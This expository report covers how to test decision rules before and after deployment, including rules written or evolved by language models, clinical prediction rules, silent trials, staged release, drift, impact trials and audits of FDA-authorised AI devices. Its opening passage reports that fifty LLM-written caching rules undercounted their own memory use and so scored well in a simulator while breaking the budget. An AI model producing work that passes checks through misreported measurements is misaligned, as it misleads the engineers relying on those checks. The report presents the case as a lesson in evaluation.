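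In *Vulcan* (2025), researchers had a language model write fifty caching rules. A cache keeps copies of data that a computer may need again, and a caching rule decides which copies to discard when space runs out. The researchers scored the rules in a simulator that relied on each rule's own count of the memory its bookkeeping used. All fifty undercounted and so exceeded their memory budget, yet the best still scored 3% to 5.1% better than discarding the oldest item first. The researchers found the problem only by reading the code.

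### Evolved rules on unfamiliar workloads

A simulator also tests a rule only on the workloads engineers give it. Researchers have studied this limit most closely in bin packing, a simplified version of job scheduling. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a rule must put each into a bin of fixed capacity, using as few bins as possible. The standard hand-written rule, best fit, chooses the fullest bin that has room for the item.

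*Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) tested five rules, evolved with the help of language models, on 6,064 problems from 12 datasets. The table shows the results for one of them, from FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system. The figures are the percentage of bins used beyond the theoretical minimum.

| Test problems | Best fit | FunSearch rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, same distribution as in the search | 4.63% | 3.66% |
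| 10,000 items, same distribution as in the search | 4.00% | 0.37% |
| All 12 datasets | 5.85% | 113.21% |

The FunSearch rule was excellent on familiar problems, but on the wider collection it used more than twice as many bins as necessary and ranked last of ten rules on every dataset. Adjusting its constants hardly helped. Another FunSearch rule did much better, ranking second overall behind best fit.

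Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out why that second rule succeeds. The rule never puts an item in a bin if that would leave between about 7 and 21 units of space, because the smallest item is 20 units and the leftover space would probably be wasted. Keeping bins open helps only if many more items arrive. With 500 items the rule used about 2% fewer bins than best fit, but with fewer than 90 items best fit did better. So the rule can lose its advantage in a shorter run even when the item sizes stay the same. Using this insight, Herrmann and Pallez wrote a simpler rule with two parameters that performed better and worked on a wider range of problems.

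*Robustness Starts with the Objective* (Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues, 2026) found the same gamble in rules that decide which requests a graphics processor should accept. The researchers evolved the rules on two days of Microsoft's records and tested them on five later days. Rules evolved for the best average turned down low-value requests in case better ones came, and gained 29.8% on average over accepting requests in order of arrival. But they did worse than that baseline on 7.5% of the request streams, mostly short ones that ended before the better requests came.

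Karimi and colleagues then changed what the search optimised. For each workload they computed

Δ = cost under the new rule − cost under the old rule,

and had the search minimise the average of Δ over the worst 5% of workloads. If that average is below zero, the average over all workloads must be below zero too, because the worst 5% cannot do better than the whole. The resulting rules lost to the baseline on fewer than 0.01% of streams, but their average gain was only 12.3%. Across seven problems, 24 of 35 searches produced a rule that passed a final test at 99% confidence, using about 28,000 fresh workloads for each problem. The guarantee covers only the kind of workload in the test.

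Some rules transfer well to similar workloads. In *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) evolved a caching rule on a week-long recording of one virtual machine's activity. It beat 14 established rules on 48% of the 105 recordings in the same collection. Rules evolved on three other recordings did so on 42%, 31% and 14%, so a developer who tested only one rule could have reached very different conclusions about how well the method generalises, depending on which rule it was.

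*AIChilles* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) searched for workloads on which evolved programs fail. Across 30 programs, it found 49 weaknesses relative to the human-written originals: 25 where the program was much slower, 11 where it used much more memory, 7 crashes and 6 worse answers. One program handed out work in batches of 20 and crashed on a valid input with only eight items to choose from. Because the search targeted failures, the count doesn't show how often they would occur in practice.

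Warning the language model about such weaknesses did not prevent them. Rejecting every candidate in which the search found a weakness did prevent them, but it eliminated a 19% gain in one application and cut a 49% gain to 3.9% in another. In a third application, the program that survived this check scored higher than the original winner. The size of an evolved rule's advantage is therefore uncertain until someone has looked for its failures.

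### Silent running

Silent running tests both the rule and the software that feeds it, using inputs as they arrive. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery for a blockage. On a random fifth of the original images, its AUROC was 0.90. The team then ran it for about four months on images from 150 new patients without showing the predictions to the treating clinicians. Its AUROC fell to 0.50, and at its preset cut-off it flagged every kidney.

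The new patients were younger and had a different mix of left and right blockages, but adjusting for age and side raised the AUROC only to 0.51. Most of the failure came from the file format. The original images were JPEGs, which alter a picture slightly to save space, and the new ones were PNGs, which don't. When the team converted the new images to JPEG before running the model, the AUROC rose to 0.84. A held-out test could not have exposed this fault, because its images were processed the same way as the training images.

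Kwong and colleagues had used the silent data to repair the model, so they retrained it and ran a second silent trial on 202 other patients. The AUROC was 0.92, but specificity was 52%, compared with 69% in the original test. The model would therefore have cleared fewer healthy children than the original test suggested.

A fall this large is probably unusual. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a silent run on 884 clinical notes over three months in 2025. Performance was somewhat lower than on past notes, which the article attributes to changes in how clinicians wrote notes and in the mix of cases.

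Silent running also measures things that a stored dataset leaves out. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists missing inputs, delays and the number of alerts as examples. According to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, the length of a silent trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. A silent test of the cystic fibrosis checklist would take more than a year, because the checklist predicts deaths at least a year ahead.

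Nobody acts on the output of a silent run, so it cannot influence the outcomes used to judge the rule. But a silent run also cannot show how people will respond to the rule. Staff may ignore its alerts or follow wrong ones. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that staff who usually act in line with a model's scores may be relying on it sensibly or too much. It adds that once a model triggers actions, those actions change the data on which it is later judged. Applicants also adapt. If a bank's software starts refusing loans above five times income, some people will overstate their income, and a silent run would not show this.

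A silent run of a treatment rule has the same gap as past records, since it pairs the rule's recommendation with the result of the physician's choice. Even for a scheduling rule, a silent run shows only part of the rule's behaviour, because the rule picks machines in a data centre arranged by the old rule. After a week of making the placements itself, it would face a different arrangement. Replay in a simulator can capture this cumulative effect, so the two tests complement each other.

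### Staged release and the rule of three

Google Cloud's workflow for AlphaEvolve ends with customers deploying the optimised program "directly into your production workloads". A more cautious operator first uses the program on perhaps 1% of cases and raises the share in steps, as long as results stay within limits set beforehand. If the operator picks the cases at random, the remaining cases serve as a comparison group and the release becomes a controlled experiment.

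*Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends a pilot in which people approve the system's actions and have a tested fallback. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends suspending a system whenever required inputs are missing or performance falls outside preset limits. Automating a rule makes the fallback harder to maintain, because if a hospital has reassigned the staff who used to make the decision, nobody is left to take it over.

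Rollback prevents further errors but does not undo earlier ones, so its value depends on how quickly people notice errors. Suppose 10,000 cases arrive each day and a serious error takes 30 days to notice. A rule released to 1% of cases would decide 3,000 cases before anyone noticed its first error, compared with 300,000 under full release.

Operators also need to know how many cases without a serious error are enough to widen the release. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no error in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *n* gives

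*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*.

An operator needs about 3,000 cases without a serious error to show with 95% confidence that such errors occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases (the rule of three). If the rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, a run of 3,000 clean cases would still happen about 5% of the time. One error raises the requirement to about 4,700 cases, and two errors raise it to about 6,300.

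If a rule makes no errors in *n* cases, its error rate is probably below 3/*n*. In the study that derived the Ottawa ankle rule, none of the 248 patients whom the rule cleared had a fracture, which is compatible with a missed fracture in up to 1 in 83 such patients.

The calculation assumes that the operator finds every error. If the operator finds only half of them, it takes 6,000 clean cases to show the same rate. The cases must also resemble later ones, so 3,000 cases from one quiet month may be a poor guide to how the rule performs in a winter epidemic. A rate just below 1 in 1,000 may be unacceptable for a rule that decides 10,000 cases a day, since it could mean nearly ten serious errors daily.

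A small release can also miss effects that appear only at scale. Applicants have little reason to adapt to a rule that decides 1% of loans. A clinic that can handle the extra referrals when a rule covers 1% of patients may be overwhelmed when it covers all of them.

### Drift and regenerated rules

Drift is a change over time in the cases, the inputs or their relation to the outcome. Dwivedula and colleagues distinguish obvious changes, such as new storage hardware, from hidden ones, such as a shift in what users request at different times of day. Drift can make a model obsolete, and *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* predicts that it will limit the life of some models.

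A rule's output is the quickest thing to monitor because it doesn't require waiting for outcomes. Suppose a rule normally flags 18% of 1,000 daily cases. Chance alone moves that share by about 1.2 percentage points from day to day, so a day with 25% flagged calls for an investigation. The kidney model, which flagged every image, would have failed this check immediately. But a stable share doesn't prove that a rule still works, and an unusual one may reflect a real epidemic rather than a fault in the rule. Operators therefore also need to track sensitivity and positive predictive value, which they can't calculate until outcomes are known.

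Developers can have a model write a new rule instead of repairing one that has drifted. Dwivedula and colleagues propose that monitoring signals trigger this automatically and that the old rule stay in service until a better one is ready. Eight searches cost them about $7 in language-model fees, so they could afford to repeat the process often. But the new rule may share no code with the old one, and the old rule's record of error-free cases doesn't carry over to it.

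Some tests are easy to repeat. Zhou and colleagues store the workloads on which earlier versions failed and run each new version on them first, though this catches only known kinds of failure. Karimi and colleagues show that if a second rule is guaranteed to beat the first, and a third to beat the second, on the same kind of workload, then the third is also guaranteed to beat the first. But drift changes the workload, and they say a new workload requires a new test.

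A developer can also run the old and new rules on the same recent cases. Where the rules agree, the old rule's recent results still apply, so reviewers can concentrate on the cases where they differ. If the rules disagree often, the count of error-free cases must restart. At 100 cases a day, a rule that changes weekly decides only 700 cases per version, enough to show an error rate below about 1 in 230 if it makes no errors. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 would require keeping each version unchanged for a month.

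## Impact studies: whether using the rule improves outcomes

A decision rule can stay accurate through external validation and silent running and still fail to improve outcomes once people use it. An impact study tests this by comparing outcomes with and without the rule. Cowley and colleagues note that the study needs a comparison group, usually clinicians giving usual care. Si, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *From bedside to bench*, cite an estimate of 10,000 new clinical prediction models a year and write that impact studies are scarce even for tools already in routine use.

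### Why an accurate rule may not help

A rule may add nothing to what clinicians already know. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) collected 46 comparisons between rules and clinicians' judgement, covering 13 medical conditions. In 36 of them, the rule and the clinicians missed a similar share of diagnoses. The rule missed fewer in only two, and in both it also raised more false alarms. In the other eight, the rule missed more. A rule that only matches clinicians adds little as advice to them, but it could still be worth automating because it would free their time.

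An accurate prediction is also of little use if nobody can act on it. Si and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts psychosis. Effective preventive treatments are scarce, so the model would prevent few cases, although it might help with planning care. They contrast this model with QRISK3, which estimates a British adult's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease and leads to evidence-based preventive treatments.

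A rule that detects most cases may still prevent few deaths, because clinicians may have already recognised the patients it flags or may ignore its alerts. These losses multiply. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of 1,000 patients have a dangerous infection and 20 of those 100 die under usual care. A rule with 80% sensitivity flags 80 of the infected patients, but clinicians had already recognised 50 of them, so only 30 are newly identified. If clinicians act on half of those 30 alerts, and early treatment prevents one death for every ten patients treated, the rule prevents 1.5 of the 20 deaths.

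A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 20 to 18.5 per 1,000 would need about 130,000 patients in each group. Researchers therefore tend to measure something that changes more, such as the number of X-rays or the time until the first dose of antibiotics, so it often remains unknown whether patients end up healthier.

### Study designs and the bias each leaves

| Design | Who gets the rule | Main weakness |
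|---|---|---|
| Individual randomisation | Chance decides for each patient | Clinicians who learn the rule may apply it to the comparison patients too, which hides its effect |
| Cluster randomisation | Chance decides for whole hospitals or practices | With few hospitals, the two groups can differ from the start |
| Stepped wedge | Every site starts without the rule and switches to it, in random order | Patients treated with the rule come later on average, so analysts must separate its effect from other changes over time |
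| Before-and-after comparison | Everyone, from a certain date | Anything else that changed around that date looks like an effect of the rule |
| Online controlled experiment | Software decides at random as each case arrives | Cases can affect each other, and the results often cover only what the software records soon afterwards |

Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, individually randomised Swedish patients who needed a low-priority ambulance at times when there were more patients than ambulances. Dispatchers prioritised some with the help of a machine-learning risk score and others in the usual way. Because sending an ambulance to one patient makes another wait, a trial of this kind has to count the harm to those who wait as well as the benefit to those who go first.

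Cluster randomisation stops clinicians from carrying the rule over to the comparison patients, but it needs many more patients. Patients in the same hospital tend to receive similar care, so each extra one adds less information. Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review of the effects of care*, adjusted for this by dividing each trial's sample size by

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC,

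where *m* is the number of patients per cluster and ICC, the intracluster correlation, is the share of the variation that comes from differences between clusters. For trials of appendicitis rules they used an ICC of 0.063. At that value, 500 patients in one hospital carry as much information as about 15 independent patients, and 1,000 patients carry hardly more. Adding hospitals helps far more than adding patients.

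Vaillancourt, Charette and colleagues (2020), in *Pragmatic Strategy Empowering Paramedics to Assess Low-Risk Trauma Patients*, planned a stepped-wedge trial in which paramedics use a rule for neck injuries to decide whom they can transport without immobilising the neck. This design suits a service that wants every site to have the rule eventually.

Researchers can also test a rule's impact at a single site by switching it on and off. Wallace, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *Framework for the impact analysis and implementation of Clinical Prediction Rules (CPRs)*, describe a study of chest pain in which the electrocardiogram printout showed the probability of a heart problem during "on" periods and only the standard header during "off" periods. They warn that trends over time can bias such studies.

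Online controlled experiments are routine for websites but rare in hospitals. Chen, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care*, used electronic alerts to run a fully automated randomised trial of fluid restriction in acute heart failure. Randomising individual cases is easier when a rule is automated than when it assists people, because software applies the rule only to the cases assigned to it, while people who learn the rule may also use it on the comparison group.

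### The C-spine trial

The Canadian C-Spine Rule helps emergency physicians decide which alert, stable patients with a head or neck injury need imaging of the cervical spine (the neck). Researchers derived the rule from data on 8,924 patients and validated it on 8,283 before testing its impact. In the validation study, it identified 161 of the 162 important injuries among patients whom physicians had fully examined.

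In *A matched-pair cluster design study protocol*, Stiell, Grimshaw and colleagues (2007) still wanted a trial because physicians might not trust the rule enough to use it. A broken neck is much more serious than a broken ankle, so physicians might be less willing to skip the X-ray. In the validation study, physicians had also failed to test neck movement, which the rule requires, in 10.2% of patients. The researchers estimated that putting the rule into practice could safely cut imaging by 25% to 50%.

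*Implementation of the Canadian C-Spine Rule*, by Stiell, Clement and colleagues, reports the results of a trial in 12 Canadian emergency departments. The researchers paired departments that ordered neck imaging at similar rates, then randomly chose one of each pair to adopt the rule. Physicians in the chosen departments agreed on a policy of following it and received an hour of teaching, pocket cards and posters. To order imaging, they had to tick the rule's criteria on the request form or give a reason for overriding it. The comparison departments continued as before, and their physicians did not know they were in a study.

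The trial covered 11,824 patients over two years, one before the change and one after. Imaging fell from 61.7% to 53.3% of patients in the departments with the rule and rose from 52.8% to 58.9% in the others, a difference of 14.5 percentage points between the two changes. Without the other six departments, a before-and-after comparison would have missed the general rise in imaging and found a fall of only 8.4 points. The effect lasted through a further year, after the researchers had withdrawn the teaching and the forms, when imaging was 53.1% in the departments with the rule and 61.7% in the others.

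The fall was smaller than Stiell and colleagues had hoped for in their protocol. They suspect that some physicians already followed the rule, since seven of the 12 departments had taken part in the validation study. Matching also did not work well, leaving a gap of nine points between the two groups in the first year.

The researchers checked for return visits over 30 days and reviewed the records of the neurosurgical centres that would have received patients with important neck injuries. They found no such injuries among patients who had gone home without imaging. The rule also flagged all 23 important injuries among patients with usable forms, a sensitivity of 100% (95% confidence interval 85% to 100%). But physicians filled in the form only when they ordered imaging, so this result doesn't test the rule on patients they sent home without it. For those patients, the evidence is that no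 important injuries were found later.

### The CT head trial

The same research group tried this approach in the same departments with the Canadian CT Head Rule, which uses seven criteria to decide who needs a CT scan after a minor head injury. The trial of 4,531 patients failed to reduce scanning. *Understanding the Canadian adult CT head rule trial* (Curran, Brehaut and colleagues, 2013) gives the rates, shown here beside those for the neck.

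| Share of patients who had imaging | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Neck, departments with the rule | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| Neck, comparison departments | 52.8% | 58.9% |
| Head, departments with the rule | 62.8% | 76.2% |
| Head, comparison departments | 67.5% | 74.1% |

Scanning rose by about 13 percentage points with the rule and 7 without it, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.16). The rule was still accurate, flagging all 88 important brain injuries among the patients whose forms were complete enough to score.

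The rule may have had little room to reduce scanning, because its validation study had suggested that about 62.4% of such patients need a scan, and the departments that adopted it were already scanning 62.8%. Even if physicians had always followed the rule, that rate could hardly have fallen, although the rise would have been prevented. Among the 909 patients with a completed form, physicians also ordered scans for 141 whom the rule had cleared.

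Curran and colleagues interviewed eight of the physicians to find out why. Seven thought the evidence for the rule was strong, but five said easy access to scanners discouraged its use, and five mentioned pressure to keep patients moving through the department. Four relied on their own judgement when unsure. The eight came from four of the six departments, and the trial included 150 physicians, so the interviews suggest explanations but don't show how common each one was.

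Wallace and colleagues report another explanation, that physicians take fewer risks when the suspected condition is more serious. This cannot be the full explanation, because a missed neck fracture can paralyse a patient and physicians still followed the neck rule. A later trial added regular feedback to the reminders. *Effectiveness of implementation strategies* reports that the scanning rate fell from 41.5% to 39.8% with this programme and from 42.9% to 42.7% without it, so again there was no clear effect.

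Two rules from the same group, with similar accuracy and the same teaching, had opposite results in the same departments. A developer cannot infer a new rule's effect from its accuracy or from the success of a similar rule in the same setting.

### Reviews of impact studies

Sanders and colleagues searched 12,511 records for randomised trials of diagnostic rules and found 27, covering 14 conditions. Only three had a patient's health as their main outcome. In 12, the main outcome was a clinical decision, such as whether to prescribe or order a test. The reviewers judged 20 of the 27 to have an unclear or high risk of bias in at least three of the six areas they examined, partly because clinicians always know whether they are using a rule.

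The results varied by condition. Rules for sore throat reduced antibiotic prescriptions by 14% (95% interval 1% to 25%). Rules for suspected appendicitis may have reduced unnecessary operations, with a pooled risk ratio of 0.68, but the interval (0.43 to 1.08) includes 1, which would mean no effect. Three trials of rules for feverish children found no improvement in care. Even the Ottawa ankle rule did not help in one trial, in which staff applied it as soon as patients arrived. Patients spent about as long in the department as under usual care, and physicians requested about as many X-rays.

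Sanders and colleagues argue that studying clinical decisions alone is not enough, because other research on diagnostic tests found that changes in decisions did not predict changes in patients' health. This is a strong objection to trials that count only prescriptions or referrals. It is weaker for a rule meant to avoid unnecessary tests, where the intended benefit is fewer tests with no additional missed injuries. The C-spine trial measured both testing and missed injuries.

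### Trials of AI decision support

Reviews of AI trials often sound more encouraging. Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, found 54 randomised trials and classified 40 as positive, nine as neutral, four as mixed and one as negative. Results were less consistent in the 15 trials of prediction and decision support than in the 22 trials of chatbots and other adaptive tools. The classification depended on each trial's main outcome and partly on how its authors interpreted it, so a positive trial did not necessarily improve patients' health. No two trials tested the same system in the same clinical context, so none of these results has been repeated in the way the top level of Reilly and Evans's scale requires.

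The review also excluded systems that consist only of fixed rules. A checklist that a language model wrote and a developer then froze is such a system, so the review would not have counted a trial of it as a trial of AI.

Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, looked at a narrower field and reached a less favourable conclusion. They found ten studies of AI tools that clinicians used on real patients, six of them randomised. Neither of the two trials that measured outcomes important to patients found a benefit. One tested a tool for childhood asthma, and the other tested a tool for muscle and joint pain, where one measure of physical function favoured usual care.

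Two of the trials tested whether AI helped clinicians find undiagnosed disease. A model that reads electrocardiograms raised new diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart from 1.6% to 2.1% of patients. A model that searches health records for signs of dementia did not raise diagnoses, which were 10.3% with the model and 12.4% without it. Clinicians assessed 27.8% of patients for dementia with the model and 29% without it, so its predictions apparently did not change what they did. Diagnoses rose to 15.4% when clinics combined the model with a questionnaire for patients. The trial does not show how much of that rise came from the model, because no group had the questionnaire alone.

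The rules in the review most similar to a distilled rule are decision trees, learned from data, for treating urinary tract infections. Treatment success rose from 75% to 80% after general practices started using them. The study was a before-and-after comparison with a control group but no randomisation. Jain and colleagues rated its risk of bias as serious, mainly because the practices may have differed or changed in other ways.

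In 2026, a trial in Kenyan primary care found that AI decision support was no better than standard care. Pkhakadze (2026) concludes in *Takeaway* that a capable AI system does not necessarily benefit patients, and that trials in ordinary clinics reveal obstacles to using it.

Sepsis alerts show how hard it can be to tell what produced a benefit. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) includes a randomised test with 598 patients in which a sepsis warning also notified a pharmacist. Patients in the warning group received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. The pharmacist may have mattered as much as the prediction, so a hospital that used the same model but alerted only a physician might not see the same gain.

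### How a rule's actions distort its measured accuracy

Acting on a rule's output changes the data people later use to judge it, so a harmful rule can look accurate and a helpful one can look useless.

Suppose 1,000 patients a year need intensive care, and 20% of those who receive it die. A program picks 200 of the 1,000 at random and flags them as too ill to benefit, and software gives their beds to other people. Without intensive care, 60% of these 200 patients die.

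Suppose another hospital uses an alert that works well. Among the 200 patients it flags, 60% would die under usual care, but prompt treatment reduces this to 20%. Of the 800 it does not flag, 10% die with or without the alert. The table shows how each rule scores in a silent run and in live use.

| Rule | Deaths among 200 flagged | Deaths among 800 others | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
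| Worthless rule, silent | 40 | 160 | 20% | 80% | 0.50 |
| Worthless rule, withholding care | 120 | 160 | 43% | 89% | 0.66 |
| Useful alert, silent | 120 | 80 | 60% | 90% | 0.75 |
| Useful alert, prompting treatment | 40 | 80 | 33% | 82% | 0.58 |

The worthless rule causes 80 deaths a year, which raises its AUROC from 0.50 to 0.66, slightly above the AUROC Michigan researchers measured for Epic's first sepsis model. If it had given every flagged patient a 60% risk of death, its predictions for them would also look perfectly calibrated. The useful alert prevents 80 deaths and appears little better than guessing. An engineer who monitored only accuracy would keep the worthless rule and switch off the useful alert.

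Retraining makes this worse. A new model fitted to the first hospital's records would learn that patients like those the program flagged usually die, because the flagged patients died without intensive care. It would then recommend withholding care from similar patients, and the records would support that recommendation.

Si and colleagues advise developers to anticipate such feedback from the start and watch for unintended consequences. The simplest protection is not to act on the rule in a random share of cases. If the first hospital sent a random 20 of the 200 flagged patients to intensive care anyway, about four of them would die. If their true death rate were 60%, about 12 would die, and the chance of four or fewer deaths would be less than one in a thousand. An impact study avoids the problem because it does not rely on the rule's accuracy. It compares deaths among all patients with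 and without the rule, which here are 280 and 200 per 1,000.

### Whether a trial with clinicians supports automated use

Clinicians could overrule the rule in most of the trials above, so the results do not directly show how it would do alone.

These trials arguably understate what automation could achieve. In the CT head trial, the rule flagged every important injury, and software that enforced it would have cancelled the 141 scans that physicians ordered against its advice, about 16% of those with a completed form. Sanders and colleagues recommend reporting both the actual impact of a rule and its potential impact if everyone had followed it. In one trial on feverish children, 42% received antibiotics, but only 31% would have under the rule. In a trial on chest pain, clinicians ordered further heart tests for 19 of 66 low-risk patients, none of whom had a serious heart problem during follow-up.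 Following the rule would have raised the share of patients who went home early from 40% to 53%. If a trial finds no benefit because clinicians ignored the rule, it provides little evidence of what the rule would achieve in automated use.

Potential impact estimates how a rule would change decisions, not how it would affect patients' health. Nobody knows how the children who received antibiotics against the rule's advice would have fared without them. Any evaluation based on past records has the same gap.

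Overrides can also prevent harm, as they did for the six patients in the Ottawa trial whose fractures the rule had missed. In the C-spine trial, physicians ordered imaging in 40 cases after reading the rule as negative, and none of these patients had a neck injury. That is reassuring, but 40 cases are too few to rule out a true injury rate of up to about 7%.

Clinicians supply some of a rule's inputs as well as deciding whether to follow its answer. Physicians in the C-spine trial had to decide whether an accident counted as dangerous, and this was one of the items they most often got wrong. Software would add up the criteria without error, but someone would still have to make that judgement. An alert may also work because it sends a physician back to the bedside, where they notice something else. Software that ordered a drug in response to the same alert would lose that benefit.

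Both arguments can be right, since the first is mainly about savings and the second about safety. Most trials do not measure how much harm overrides prevent, but researchers could easily do so by recording every override. Suppose a rule clears 5,000 patients and clinicians order a scan for 100 of them anyway. Those 100 scans would show how many cases automation would have missed beyond those that the clinicians also missed. Overrides in the other direction are less informative. In the CT head trial, physicians did not scan six patients whom the rule had flagged, so the only evidence about them is whether they became ill later.

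If clinicians in a trial almost always followed the rule, and their few overrides revealed no problems with it, the trial is reasonable evidence for automating the rule in the same setting with the same inputs. If clinicians often overrode the rule, the developer needs a new trial that randomises cases between the rule alone and the rule with a clinician who can override it.

Hospitals can automate the call for help and leave treatment decisions to clinicians. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of an alert that calls the hospital's rapid response team without waiting for a nurse or physician. The team treats patients who suddenly get worse. The automatic calls were associated with fewer deaths in hospital and with more callouts. Something other than the calls may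 explain the lower mortality, and the extra callouts take the team's time away from other patients. But when an alarm is false, the clinicians who arrive can still decide to do nothing. The study therefore supports automating the call, but not the choice of treatment.

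## Surveys and case reports: which stages AI pipelines skip, and what followed

Few AI models reach an impact study, and many published ones have no clear test on new cases. Several reviews have recorded how far researchers, device makers and hospitals go in testing. The best evidence on rules applied to people without adequate testing comes from official inquiries and one study of a commercial algorithm.

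### Reviews of published models

Physicians diagnose chronic kidney disease from blood and urine tests. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 169 studies from 2021 to 2026 that used AI to detect or predict the disease, and sorted them by how the researchers had tested their models.

| Test of the model | Studies | Share |
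|---|---|---|
| No clearly identifiable independent test | 136 | 80% |
| Held-out cases from the same source | 12 | 7% |
| Later cases from the same source | 0 | 0% |
| Cases from other hospitals or regions | 17 | 10% |
| An independent outside cohort | 4 | 2% |

The first row probably makes the field look worse than it is, because it includes studies that did not describe their data split clearly and apparently also those that relied on cross-validation alone. The count of 21 studies with external validation is more reliable, because researchers who test a model in another hospital rarely fail to report it.

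Scores fell in the outside tests, from an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.85 in one study and from a C-index of 0.903 to 0.851 in another. The C-index is a version of AUROC for outcomes that occur over time. Only 12 of the 169 studies checked calibration.

Most of the models also detected kidney disease that patients already had, which is easier than what the papers' titles suggested. In 122 studies, researchers measured the predictors and the disease at about the same time. Many of these models used the same blood tests that physicians use to make the diagnosis, much as AgentScore's checklist for acute kidney injury used creatinine. Only 46 studies clearly predicted a later event, such as kidney failure.

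Suleiman and colleagues rated 164 of the 169 studies at high risk of bias in their evaluation and none at low risk. With 97% of studies in one category, the ratings do little to separate the better studies from the worse. They also searched only one database, so they may have missed some studies.

Testing on outside data was somewhat more common for models of acute kidney injury in intensive care. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, found 47 studies that built a model, and 14 of them (30%) tested it on outside data, about twice the share among 572 intensive-care models of all kinds. Only two of the 47 studies followed patients forward, and the rest used existing records. Shi and colleagues excluded papers that only validated another team's model, so a model that another team tested later would still count as untested.

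One study in their summary of results reported 100% sensitivity and specificity but an AUROC of 0.94. A model that makes no errors must have an AUROC of 1, so these figures cannot come from the same patients. The perfect scores probably come from the derivation data.

### Devices authorised by the FDA

Companies that sell AI for diagnosis or treatment in the United States often need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most use the 510(k) route, by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. According to *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, 924 of the 950 AI devices the FDA had authorised by June 2024 (97%) came through this route.

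Two 2026 papers examined the public evidence for AI-enabled medical devices. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues) looked for any study of clinical performance, while *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues) looked for registered trials.

| Audit | Devices | Public evidence |
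|---|---|---|
| *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* | 717 radiology devices, to June 2024 | 33 (5%) tested prospectively; 56 (8%) tested with a person in the loop |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 devices, to August 2024 | Clinical study for 505 (56%), none for 218 (24%), no information for 180 (20%) |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 devices, to December 2025 | Registered trial for 34 (2.5%); main outcome was patients' health for 3 (0.2%) |

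Devices that have been studied clinically may still lack strong evidence. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that only 8% of the investigations behind the 903 devices were prospective and 2% were randomised trials. Of the 34 registered trials, 28 used accuracy or another indirect measure as their main outcome, and nine enrolled fewer than 100 people.

The figure of three devices is probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries and searched for published outcome studies by device and manufacturer name. They could have missed a trial that started after authorisation or a paper that used a different product name. They also acknowledge that some of the FDA's device monitoring is not public.

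Not every device needs a trial that measures deaths. Radiology accounts for 78% of the 1,357 devices, and a program that outlines an organ on a scan can be useful if it saves a radiologist time without adding errors. The case for an outcome trial is much stronger for software that chooses a treatment, but only three of the 34 trials concerned treatment.

### Whether hospitals test what they use

A hospital can make up for some of the missing evidence by testing a model on its own patients. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey of American hospitals and found that 71% used predictive AI built into their record system in 2024. The next table covers 1,587 of those hospitals.

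| Type of check | At least some models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Monitoring after the model went into use | 79% | 58% |

Testing had become more common since the previous year, when 63% had checked all or most of their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. MedTech Dive reports similar figures, 61% and 44%, from a separate analysis of the 2023 survey.

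These figures seem to conflict with Wong and colleagues' observation that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without checking them on their own patients. The explanation may lie partly in what counts as a check. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, the survey asked what proportion of models the hospital had evaluated on its own data. A hospital could count a model as evaluated after reviewing fifty alerts or after a study of 50,000 admissions. The respondent was usually the chief information officer, and 15% of respondents did not know whether anyone had tested for accuracy. About half of the hospitals did not respond.

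In 2026, a smaller survey by the Pennsylvania hospital system UPMC and the firm KLAS Research covered just over two dozen health system leaders. Of these, 92% said they evaluated outside AI tools before using them. Their methods ranged from formal protocols to small pilots and informal checks. Only 44% had a dedicated testing platform, and the leaders did not agree on how to measure success.

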